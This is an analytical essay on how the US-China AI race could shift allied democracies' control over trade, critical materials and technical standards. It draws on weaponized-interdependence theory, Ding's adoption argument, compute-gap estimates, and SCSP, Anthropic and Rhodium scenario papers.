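# How AI race outcomes would affect allied states' control over trade, materials and technical standards

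## The claim that an AI lead brings control over other states

The AI race is the contest, mainly between the United States and China, to build, adopt and export the most capable artificial intelligence. It has no agreed end point. Many writers in strategic and security studies argue that the state that leads in military and economic AI would gain control over other states, including those that never tried to lead. This claim matters to democracies tied to the United States by treaty or close partnership, such as the EU members, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. These states depend on both the United States and China for trade, materials and technology, and could lose some control over all three whichever of the two leads.

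The strongest form of the claim is that AI improves almost everything a state does, so a lead in AI becomes a lead in weapons and economic output. The leader's firms would come to own the models, data centres and cables that other economies run on. Other states could not build their own in time, especially if the best AI helps to build the next AI, so they would accept the leader's terms.

*Regulation is Not Enough*, an essay in the American law and policy outlet Just Security, comes close to making this claim. It urges democracies to win a race for "AI supremacy" and expects the result to depend on technology, ownership of infrastructure and the use of private firms in national strategy. It argues that firms that own the infrastructure can choose which states and companies get to train or run AI. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes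 a more everyday threat. A technology firm in a dispute over taxes or content moderation could cut a weaker state off from data, models or compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI).

In these accounts, an AI lead could give a state four kinds of control over others. The leader might be able to read, filter or interrupt the data that crosses borders. It might control supplies, from minerals and chips to access to the AI models themselves. It might write the international rules on trade and AI safety. And it might own or design technical infrastructure, such as cloud services, telecoms networks and government software, where an early choice of technical standard can tie a country to one group of suppliers for years.

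### The steps the claim needs

Getting from "ahead in AI" to "in control of others" takes five steps.

1. One state has clearly better AI than its rivals, or much more of it.
2. That lead gives the state a military or economic advantage.
3. The state holds a central place in networks that others use, so that their payments, data, chips or models pass through something it can reach.
4. Its government has the will to exploit that place, and the legal means to do so.
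5. The states on the receiving end cannot find or build a substitute in time.

If any step fails in a given case, the conclusion fails, at least for that case. The last three steps can also hold without the first two. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals, some of which are essential to strong magnets, and it would do so even if it had never trained a language model. So an episode in which one state pressures another is evidence that an AI lead brings control only if the lead contributed to that pressure.

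### Watching the hub and closing it

The usual theory behind the third step is weaponized interdependence, which the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) proposed and named. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor turns its position in a network into bargaining power over others.

The theory starts from how networks grow. A newcomer tends to connect to whichever node already has the most connections, because a service is worth more when everyone else uses it and because one central operator is cheaper than many small ones. Over some years, a few nodes become hubs that carry most of the traffic. Leaving a hub is difficult unless many users leave together, which they rarely manage to arrange. Businesses build these hubs for profit, not statecraft, but a government with authority over one gains leverage over those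 who depend on it.

Control of a network's hub gives a state two kinds of power. The "panopticon effect" is the power to watch what passes through the hub, and the "chokepoint effect" is the power to cut others off from it. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions, has been used in both ways. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and secretly used them to trace terrorist money. SWIFT could hardly refuse, since it kept a mirror copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure and with its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, barred SWIFT from serving targeted Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank.

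Building an alternative does not always remove the risk of outside control, as SWIFT's history shows. European banks and American competitors of the First National City Bank of New York set up SWIFT in the 1970s because they feared depending on that bank's own messaging system. They put the headquarters near Brussels. SWIFT was so successful that it became the hub, and the US government learned to use it for its own purposes.

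Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a network hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions suited to the purpose. For the internet, the United States met the second condition only in part. Under the PRISM programme, American agencies could compel technology companies to hand over records on foreigners without allied consent. But Washington had no comparable means of ordering those companies to cut other countries off, so surveillance was much easier than denying access. Some markets, such as oil, have enough suppliers and trade freely enough that no single point controls them.

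AI is more like SWIFT at some layers and more like oil at others. When a ministry uses a closed model over the cloud, the provider can log each request and end the service, and so can a government that can compel the provider. Users can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own machines. Its maker may have shaped how it answers, but cannot read the queries or withdraw the copy. Users also seem to have less reason to converge on a single hub for models than for payments. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks are on it, whereas a hospital gains rather little from using the same model as a hospital across the border. Advanced chips fit the theory better, since few firms can make them and a new maker would need years to start.

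If private firms own the hub, their government may not control how it is used. Segal describes a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. During the dispute, he says, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its model in operations in Iran. In China, by his account, the Communist Party is plainly in command of the firms, even where their interests diverge. If that is right, China would have less trouble with the fourth step than the United States would, though it would still need the hub.

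### Ding's case for adoption over invention

The first two steps rest on an older idea about how states become powerful. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes Drezner's version, in which great powers became hegemons through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". On this view, the innovating state gets far ahead in a few new industries, and profits and weapons follow.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this claim gets the history wrong. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), a review for the IMF, summarizes the argument of his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Long-run growth comes from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that have uses in nearly every sector, and how widely each nation adopts them decides its ranking. Adoption takes a long time and depends on things like training enough engineers.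 In chemistry, one of the book's cases, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and pharmaceuticals in the 19th century, but its methods relied on highly trained chemists working in batches and did not spread easily. The United States turned chemical engineering into a standard discipline and became the leader.

The argument is mostly unfavorable to China when applied to the AI race. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports that a 2023 paper by Ding rates China's capacity to spread new technology well below what mainstream accounts suggest. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argues that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things in the AI race, and that the United States is better than China at diffusion.

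His account predicts a better outcome for allied states than the strong claim does. A country without a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) could still grow as fast as the country that invented it, or faster, if its firms, hospitals and ministries put AI to use. A lead of a few months at the frontier would matter little compared with ten years of adoption. An allied government that believed this would spend less on a national champion and more on skills.

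One objection to that prediction is that advanced models may speed up AI development. If they can, Segal notes, the gap between leaders and followers could widen until middle powers never catch up. Being first would then matter a great deal. Ding's historical evidence cannot settle whether this will happen, because it comes from technologies, such as dyes, that did not improve themselves.

The other objection seems more immediate to countries that adopt technology developed elsewhere. Ding explains which countries become rich and powerful, but says much less about which can cut off another's access to technology. A country that learned to build generators in 1900 could keep producing electricity even if the inventor's government objected. A country that runs its tax office on a foreign model in a foreign data centre has adopted AI successfully, but has also given others leverage over it.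 Adoption can therefore increase a country's exposure to foreign control, depending on what it adopts. Running open-weight models on domestic machines is the obvious way to get the growth without giving others that leverage.

Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, raise a different objection to the claim. They distinguish being ahead in technology from having others follow you. Usain Bolt was the fastest sprinter in history, they observe, but his competitors did not regard him as their leader. Buying a product also does not mean accepting the seller's rules. Their main example is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, which offered capable equipment at good prices, yet many countries followed the United States in banning it.

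This is a serious problem for the part of the claim about international rules, because a rule works only if someone accepts it. It is less of a problem for the rest, because Fang and Zhang define leadership as something followers join and set coercion aside. An ally that obeys because it fears losing its chip supply is not a follower in their sense, but it has still lost control.

### Three ways the race could go

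China could pull ahead in AI, the United States could pull far ahead, or the two could stay near parity. An allied state can lose control over trade, materials or technical standards in any of these cases, though in different ways.

If China leads, allies face the danger that the American literature describes most often, and published scenarios work it out in detail. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, sketches a version in which China builds the digital systems of most of the world's governments. The scenario is an odd fit for the strong claim because it depends little on a Chinese lead in models. McBride expects both the United States and China to keep leading at the frontier. China reaches its position through export and adoption, much as Ding would expect, because the United States withdraws or underinvests and the EU fails to become competitive.

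If the United States were far ahead, its allies would depend on a friendly state, which has had mixed results in the past. In 2018 Washington left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, many of them aimed at foreign firms with no presence in the United States. The EU objected and resisted a new cut-off from SWIFT, but SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions anyway, saying that it did so for the stability of the financial system. European governments had helped cut Iranian institutions off from SWIFT in 2012, but could not prevent the 2018 cut-off. In McBride's similar scenario for AI, the United States concentrates on closed frontier systems that it is reluctant to share, while Europe and India, possibly with China, offer weaker open-source systems to everyone else.

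Allies have some protection in this second case. Farrell and Newman argue that West European states are the most likely to control important hubs themselves or to build credible alternatives, and that they tolerate American pressure only while they gain more from the arrangement than they lose. Too much pressure would give them a reason to leave, which restrains Washington, although the restraint works slowly.

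Near parity gives an ally two possible suppliers, so it can use the option of buying from one to bargain with the other. Fang and Zhang expect the rivalry to depend on which power can attract and keep followers, which ought to give followers more bargaining power. But each power also has a strong motive to punish the other's customers. Under the Huawei bans, for example, a country that wants to stay inside one system gives up the right to buy from its rival. Both powers can also hold chokepoints at once, in different materials or layers, leaving an ally exposed to both.

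An ally probably keeps the most control where it contributes something the leader lacks. In the most favourable of McBride's scenarios, the United States and the EU export a product together. The United States supplies infrastructure and capital, and the EU has a say because the product depends on its experience with digital identity and data exchange systems that work across borders.

### The race in December 2026

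At the end of 2026, the two countries are fairly close in models and the United States is far ahead in compute, so the situation does not match any one of these outcomes.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the first gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. The best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights were released in November. Laboratories may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private, so the true gap between the United States and China could be larger or smaller.

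Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for the best open-weight model in hacking and cyber defence, the capability with the clearest military use.

In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further behind than the best Chinese one. This may be the comparison's most uncomfortable result for allied governments, because a government that wants a model no foreign power can withdraw gets a better one from China than from its own ally.

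RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and that the United States would keep its advantage in the number and quality of its chips. The forecast about models was a little too bold, but the one about chips has held up well. Segal puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 percent, against 15 percent for China.

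Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted cooling units on satellite images to estimate the size of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that it is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 percent of the size of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about an eighth at the top of the range. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

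Comparing countries by their biggest buildings is crude, but estimates of chip output point the same way. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each chip by the number of chips and find that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. They attribute the gap to export controls, the licensing rules that restrict what foreigners can buy, and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The fifth step of the claim therefore holds for China, which still has no full substitute despite years of warning and a great deal of money.

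Electricity is not holding China back. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) treats China's power supply as what could narrow the gap. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts American capacity across all types of data centres at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and China's at over 24, a much smaller difference than the one in chips.

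China also rents computing capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays the *South China Morning Post*, puts the foreign cloud capacity available to China in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s, or about twelve times the capacity at Horinger, with 2.8 million expected by the end of 2027. A count of sites inside China therefore understates what Chinese laboratories can use, and the laboratories depend on machines in other jurisdictions.

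China's chip supply limits what it can offer abroad. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home. Foreign customers can download Chinese models freely, but they will mostly have to run them on non-Chinese chips.

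## Two American accounts of losing, from 2022 and 2026

Two American organisations have written detailed accounts of what losing to China would mean. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a privately funded policy group chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote the first in 2022. SCSP grew out of a national commission on AI that Congress had ordered, but also covered other technologies. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote the second in 2026. Both wrote for Washington, so allied governments have to work out what the accounts imply for them.

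### SCSP's picture of defeat

*A Contested Future*, the introduction to SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), has a passage headed "What Does Losing Look Like?" that makes seven predictions about a world in which China has won "the overall technology competition". That competition is much broader than the AI race and includes chips, 5G telecoms networks, batteries, biotechnology and nuclear power. SCSP thought China was already ahead in some of these fields, such as 5G and batteries, and that the United States had a small lead in AI.

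SCSP called this outcome plausible but gave no probability. It expected the years from 2025 to 2030 to be decisive, so a check at the end of 2026 is early.

The central prediction for allied states concerns spheres of influence. Nations that rely on Chinese technology, including American allies, would "swing into the PRC's political orbit" (PRC stands for People's Republic of China). A country already tied to China by trade and physical infrastructure would come to depend on it further by buying Chinese networks and platforms. Its government would know what it could lose in a crisis and avoid crossing Beijing. In calmer times, it would support China in multilateral bodies and let China take data from the networks.

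This can work without China ever making a threat. The loss of control is therefore hard to see from outside, because a government that keeps quiet out of fear looks much like one with no opinion. SCSP thought the process had already begun in 2022, with dependent countries voting differently in international bodies and changing their position on Taiwan. It named no countries, so the claim is hard to check.

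The Netherlands offers a partial test. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all the machines that print circuits onto advanced chips. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), notes that China was ASML's biggest market in 2025. That gave the Dutch government a strong reason not to offend Beijing, yet it restricted ASML's sales to China. Späth attributes this to Washington's threat to withhold critical American components used in the machines.

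Dependence changed an ally's behaviour, roughly as SCSP's mechanism would suggest, but the dependence was on the United States. The case doesn't show what would happen to an ally that relied on Chinese networks, because China was ASML's customer, not its supplier. Many allies rejected Huawei's equipment, so few of them are in the position SCSP describes.

### The other six predictions

SCSP expected China to capture most of the value of the new technologies, while the United States and its allies lost most of the jobs and growth. Manufacturing has moved some way in this direction. *Did the U.S. Just Lose Its AI Advantage to China?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that trade in AI computing hardware rose by more than 56 percent in the first half of 2026 and helped drive record Chinese exports. Späth cites an estimate that the Chinese carmaker BYD can build a rival to Tesla's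 Model 3 for 15 percent less than it costs Tesla to build the Model 3 in Shanghai.

SCSP's prediction that Chinese companies would take over cloud services has failed so far. In December 2025, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. American providers dominate the European cloud market. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) estimates that chips from Nvidia, an American company, make up as much as two thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity. An ally can thus lose factories to China while depending on American firms for computing, a combination that SCSP did not consider.

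SCSP also feared that countries would copy China's model of government, and that China's idea of a "sovereign" internet, which each state controls within its borders, would spread on Chinese infrastructure. Democracies would then retreat into separate networks to protect themselves. Some of that retreat is under way. Späth describes governments "from the EU to China" making rules to keep valuable data at home. But the EU has its own reasons for such rules, and American companies dominate its cloud market, so it is hard to blame the rules on Chinese platforms.

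The internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller doubt that network equipment carries political values. In a passage Jeffrey Ding quotes in his ChinAI newsletter issue *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, they compare the fear that Chinese technology will spread repression to the old American hope that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and they see no reason why a Chinese version should make a free country repressive. This seems right about forms of government, but it doesn't address an ally's worry that a foreign supplier could read its data or switch off a service.

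SCSP also predicted that China would be able to hack the world's power grids, ports and banks, because everyone would depend on its components. Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) of already hacking governments and companies across the world. But hackers can break into American or European equipment too, so intrusions alone are weak evidence that buying Chinese products is dangerous. The most powerful hacking tool of 2026 was an American model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It could find more than ten thousand weaknesses in systems believed to be highly secure, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

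The military prediction, that American superiority would erode and China would annex Taiwan, has not come true. The last prediction, about supplies, has come closest to being right, though not because of any lead in AI. China has restricted rare earth exports since 2025, as SCSP warned it might, but the American depression that SCSP imagined has not followed. SCSP also expected China to cut off advanced chips, 92 percent of which came from Taiwan by the estimate it used. Instead, the United States and its allies have cut off chips to China.

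SCSP's 2022 account of a cut-off describes a crippled American military and a ruined American economy, but hardly mentions allied states. They come up later, among the options for American leaders, one of which is to "sacrifice allies to secure a place in a different world order".

### Anthropic's four fronts

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on May 14, 2026, covers only AI and looks just two years ahead. It assumes that whichever political systems produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it. It forecasts that by 2028 AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", and it treats the CCP as the authoritarian regime best placed to use such AI for repression and war.

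Anthropic dislikes the word "race", because it suggests a finish line. It describes a continuing contest on four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
- **Global distribution:** which countries supply the AI stack, from chips to applications, on which the world economy runs.
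- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

The paper ranks intelligence first, partly because better models win customers, which helps adoption and distribution. It also concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. This partly supports Ding's view that adoption decides which nations rise. The paper says little more about resilience. Distribution matters most to allied states because it determines whose systems they use and who can withdraw them.

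### How compute is supposed to compound

The paper's main argument is that an advantage in compute grows by itself. A laboratory with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments, and those experiments uncover better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. As AI models do more of the research, extra chips also act as extra researchers, and each generation of models helps build the next. Anthropic expects the advantage to spread to semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, where advanced models should speed up research.

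The United States has had far more compute than China for years, yet the best Chinese models are still only months behind. Anthropic says this is because China has been getting American technology by other routes. Smugglers bring in chips, and American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. They train models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation, and Anthropic says they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs.

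The claim about renting has independent support. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In its view, Chinese companies avoided renting inside the United States because Washington can gather intelligence more easily there.

Closing these routes should widen the gap if they are the reason it is small, but will do less if the reason is good Chinese engineering. The two explanations are hard to separate because Chinese laboratories have had some access to American technology for as long as the controls have existed. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* names limited capital alongside export controls as a constraint on Chinese laboratories, and McGuire puts American cloud companies' spending on AI data centres at seven times that of their Chinese competitors.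 This difference in spending would remain under tighter chip rules, which makes Anthropic's forecast of a durable lead a little more plausible than its argument about chips alone would.

Ding objects more to Anthropic's account of what would follow from a lead. Anthropic writes that a regime with a new military capability could field it "in weeks, not years". Ding found in his research that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, because Chinese businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing. AI may improve itself, which electricity could not do, but the history of electricity could still be a good guide to how quickly armies and ministries change.

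### The two scenarios

In the first scenario, Washington tightens export controls, blocks distillation and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. Every frontier laboratory is in the United States, and China has nothing comparable to the best models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The world economy relies on American AI, while Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a few autocracies. The lead attracts partners, who strengthen it further by enlarging the market for American AI and joining the coalition that sets AI norms. The United States can also use its advantage to press Beijing on AI governance and trade.

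In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster. Chinese military hackers gain further access to infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Data centres from Huawei and Alibaba become common around the world, especially in poorer countries. These data centres use older chips and second-tier models, but they are cheap, and customers can run the models on their own premises. China can spare the older chips because American chips, whether bought, smuggled or rented, meet its needs at home. Anthropic thinks these data centres would give the CCP "significant influence" over the markets they serve.

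China never takes the lead in this second scenario, although the paper's introduction refers to it "even overtaking America". Anthropic counts too small an American lead as a loss. The United States had not met this high standard by December 2026, when the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind. The cheap data centres had not appeared, and Huawei had put off exporting its AI chips.

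### Where the compute figures come from

Anthropic cites an analysis showing that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. The figures match McGuire's, which he calculated in the same way as Somala and Bye, using the two companies' published roadmaps.

These are McGuire's generous estimates for Huawei, which assume that it makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, against 6.75 million and about 10.1 million for Nvidia. Huawei would make about 30 percent as many chips as Nvidia in 2026 but only 4 percent as much computing power, because the average Nvidia chip is roughly seven times as powerful. With half as many Huawei chips, which McGuire considers closer to the public evidence, the share of computing power is under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute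 in June 2026, Feith relayed a similar estimate of 1 to 2 percent from the Institute for Progress, another American think tank.

Other measures make the gap look much smaller. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. CSIS counted the chips each country has, whoever made them, and acknowledged that the gap in computing power is wider. McGuire compares two companies' annual production. The CSIS count is a better guide to what Chinese laboratories can train today, while McGuire's comparison is a better guide to how fast the gap will grow and how many chips China could spare for export. Anthropic also cites a study forecasting that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions, but that ratio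 doesn't measure the present lead.

The forecasts for 2028 disagree more seriously. Anthropic expects China's chipmakers to remain years behind. The brokerage Bernstein expects China to produce more AI chips than its own market demands by then, according to a projection that Forkast reported in 2026. Whether there is a surplus depends largely on how demand is defined, since Chinese companies might want far more computing power if it were cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end market in 2026, well short of a surplus.

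If Bernstein is right, the second scenario in Anthropic's paper could happen even if the paper's policies were adopted. The paper has China exporting chips because American chips fill the gap at home, but Bernstein forecasts that China would have chips to export without any American ones. Stopping smugglers and closing rented data centres would then do little to keep cheap Chinese systems out of allied markets.

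### What an ally could refuse

The first scenario treats "America and our allies" as one actor with one interest. Anthropic credits the compute lead partly to allied companies, namely TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Yet all the frontier laboratories end up in the United States, and Washington holds the bargaining power over Beijing. The paper does not discuss what an ally could refuse to do before that point.

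Anthropic wants tighter limits on the sale of chipmaking machines and on the servicing of machines already in China. Dutch and Japanese companies would lose business as a result, and their governments might prefer to refuse. Späth describes the MATCH Act, a bill that American lawmakers proposed in May 2026, which would require allies to follow American export controls. Allied governments would then have little say in whether the AI lead is worth the lost business.

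Allies have more legal freedom to turn down American data centres and models, but they have few ready alternatives. The EU has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Späth thinks it can realistically hope for no more in the near term than a "managed dependence" on American cloud companies, in which it negotiates the terms and spreads the risk where it can.

Anthropic concludes that Chinese data centres would give Beijing influence over the countries that use them. By the same reasoning, American data centres should give Washington influence over its customers. The paper leaves this out, even while it recommends "locking in" American infrastructure abroad.

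The best defence is that an ally may reasonably prefer the United States as a supplier because it has elections, independent courts and treaties with these countries. But this argument depends on how Washington is likely to use its power, which a new administration can change. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's own most advanced models.

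Ding questions whether allies would face a choice between two complete systems. The American company Perplexity let its subscribers use the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and had earlier offered a version of another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, retrained to remove censorship. An ally could similarly run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips in a European data centre. The ally would still depend on others, but no single government could take the whole system away. Neither of Anthropic's scenarios allows for such an arrangement.

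### A seller's advice

Anthropic wants the American government to promote exports of the kind of product Anthropic sells. Rules against distillation would protect its models from cheaper imitations, and tighter chip controls would hold back some of its competitors. The Chinese state press had its own reasons to be hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that it advised Washington to slow China down instead of calling for cooperation.

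Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the arguments wrong. McGuire's figures and Carnegie's account of rented chips support important parts of the case without relying on Anthropic's word. The company also hasn't always chosen sales over caution. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April. By September its leaders, along with those of OpenAI and others, had made new commitments on a proposed AI slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) examined. The May paper had already argued that a large lead would give democracies time to set rules, so the later position isn't a complete reversal.

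Anthropic's interest matters more where the paper offers judgment instead of evidence. Readers can check the paper's figures for Huawei's output against other estimates. It is much harder to check whether an allied ministry would be better off with a long commitment to American suppliers, and Anthropic stands to gain if the answer is yes.

In *The Race to What?*, a response to a later essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks how an edge in frontier models becomes military domination. He also asks why manufacturing, minerals and alliances get little attention when people discuss such a lead. These are mostly things that allied states and China have and American laboratories lack. Leaving them out makes the leader look more self-sufficient than it is, and its allies look less able to bargain than they are.

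### Sufficient AI without a lead

Späth's broader objection is that the AI race is two contests. For the United States and China, coming second is a serious loss that grows over time. Falling behind matters less for other states, because they can get AI that is good enough for most purposes, including logistics, economic automation, government services and even battlefield targeting, without building frontier models. He argues that the states that do well will be those that choose their dependencies carefully and learn to use the AI available to them. Like Ding, he gives allies little reason to spend heavily on a frontier model of their own.

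His evidence is a pattern he calls a rubber band, in which companies with closed models pull ahead and open models then catch up, lately within three to six months. Distillation is a major reason they catch up. A government can adapt one of these open models to its own language and tasks for much less than it would cost to train a new one.

Ukraine, which has no frontier laboratory of its own, seems to support his view. It has more than 200 companies working on AI-powered drones, and in April 2026 its army captured an enemy position using only unmanned machines. But Späth's account of the American campaign against Iran earlier that year suggests that the best model and a great deal of compute are still worth having for some military tasks. In that campaign, the Pentagon's Maven system, which used Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

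The case for "good enough" models is least convincing in cybersecurity. A hospital can keep using an older model for paperwork after a better one appears, but an older model that looks for security flaws in its network may stop being useful if an attacker has the newer one. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Only partners Anthropic selected could use it. A government waiting for an open model to catch up would have been exposed for months, and would then still have needed the chips to run it. Späth himself expects access to compute to become more important as models grow more capable and more expensive to run.

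Späth calls the rubber band an observation about the recent past and warns that states relying on open models would be "stranded" if distillation stopped working. Stopping distillation is one of Anthropic's main recommendations, and Anthropic also sees Chinese laboratories starting to keep their best models to themselves. If its first scenario came about, allies could therefore lose the open models that give them some independence from the United States. Anthropic doesn't discuss this drawback, which may be the best reason for an ally to hesitate before supporting the whole programme.

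### The price of holding China back

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in mid-2025, attacks the policy that Anthropic would recommend a year later and names the company as one of the policy's chief supporters. It argues that American chip controls cost more than they achieve, and that allies bear much of the burden. Washington's rules of October 2022 drew Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will. The article puts the damage to the industry, including ASML, Samsung and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, at hundreds of billions of dollars. China's retaliation with controls on critical minerals added to the costs.

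The article also warns that the rivalry makes it harder to agree on international rules for dangerous AI, which would need China's participation. It says the rivalry pushes laboratories and governments towards secrecy, so that allies are "increasingly left out of the loop" about how close anyone is to AI that matches or surpasses humans. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to win with chips from Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. The article proposes direct talks between Washington and Beijing, with Britain as a mediator in a wider process on AI safety.

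McGuire's data are the best evidence against the claim that control is an illusion. The Cairo Review expected the pressure on Chinese companies to ease as domestic chips improved, and it cited Schmidt, SCSP's chair, as now accepting that the controls had sped up China's progress. According to McGuire, Huawei was falling further behind. China's best factories were still limited to an older manufacturing process, and the chip Huawei planned for 2026 was less powerful than the one it already had. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its largest chip programmes years before the controls, so it would probably have sought self-sufficiency anyway.

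The two sides also disagree about what China would do with the chips. The Cairo Review describes China's leading AI companies as civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Anthropic answers that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that it uses to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both claims can be true, since a military can use models from a company with which it has few ties, particularly if anyone can download them.

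None of this answers the complaint about allies, because controls can work as intended and still harm countries that had little part in designing them. The article doesn't show how it calculated its estimate of hundreds of billions, so the figure is hard to assess. Trade in AI hardware grew rapidly in 2026, which suggests that the industry as a whole has coped. The warning about secrecy has held up better. Within a year, Anthropic was limiting outside access to its most powerful model to users it selected, and the US government was deciding which foreigners could use it.

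## Rhodium's two futures for 2035

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) estimates separately how much of each layer of AI technology the United States, its allies and China supply, whereas SCSP and Anthropic treat allied states mostly as part of the American side. The study then describes two versions of 2035, "Winning" and "Game Over".

The five authors work for the Rhodium Group, a New York firm that researches China's economy, climate change and energy for companies and governments. Four belong to its corporate advisory group. The authors describe the work as independent and nonpartisan and name no sponsor. In the acknowledgments, they thank two people for their part in an "original study" that the document does not identify.

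The "hubris" in the title refers to Washington's. Goujon and colleagues think American officials expect the US lead in chips, cloud computing and frontier models to last, and expect other governments to give up sovereignty for a share in it. They want a coalition of equals, or something closer to one, and use the two futures to argue for it. They call the futures a choice and don't give a probability for either.

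### From market shares to scores

Rhodium divides the AI stack into eight layers, the layers into parts and many of the parts into products. For each product, it measures a bloc's share of world production based on factory location. Where it lacks that figure, it uses the market share of companies headquartered there. The score is about four times the share, ranging from 0 ("dependent") for no share to 4 ("dominant") for the whole market. Rhodium averages the product scores to score each part, then averages the part scores to score each layer.

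Goujon and colleagues give the "G7+" a score of 3.2 for the chip layer. The "G7+" is Rhodium's name for the G7, the whole EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. The 3.2 is the average of these states' scores for chipmaking equipment (3.5), chipmaking materials (3.7), older types of chip (2.0), the most advanced chips (3.6) and memory (3.1). The equipment score is itself an average across ten kinds of equipment. For example, the G7+ scores 4.0 for lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, because it makes all of them, and 2.9 for one type of cleaning machine, because it makes 72 percent of them.

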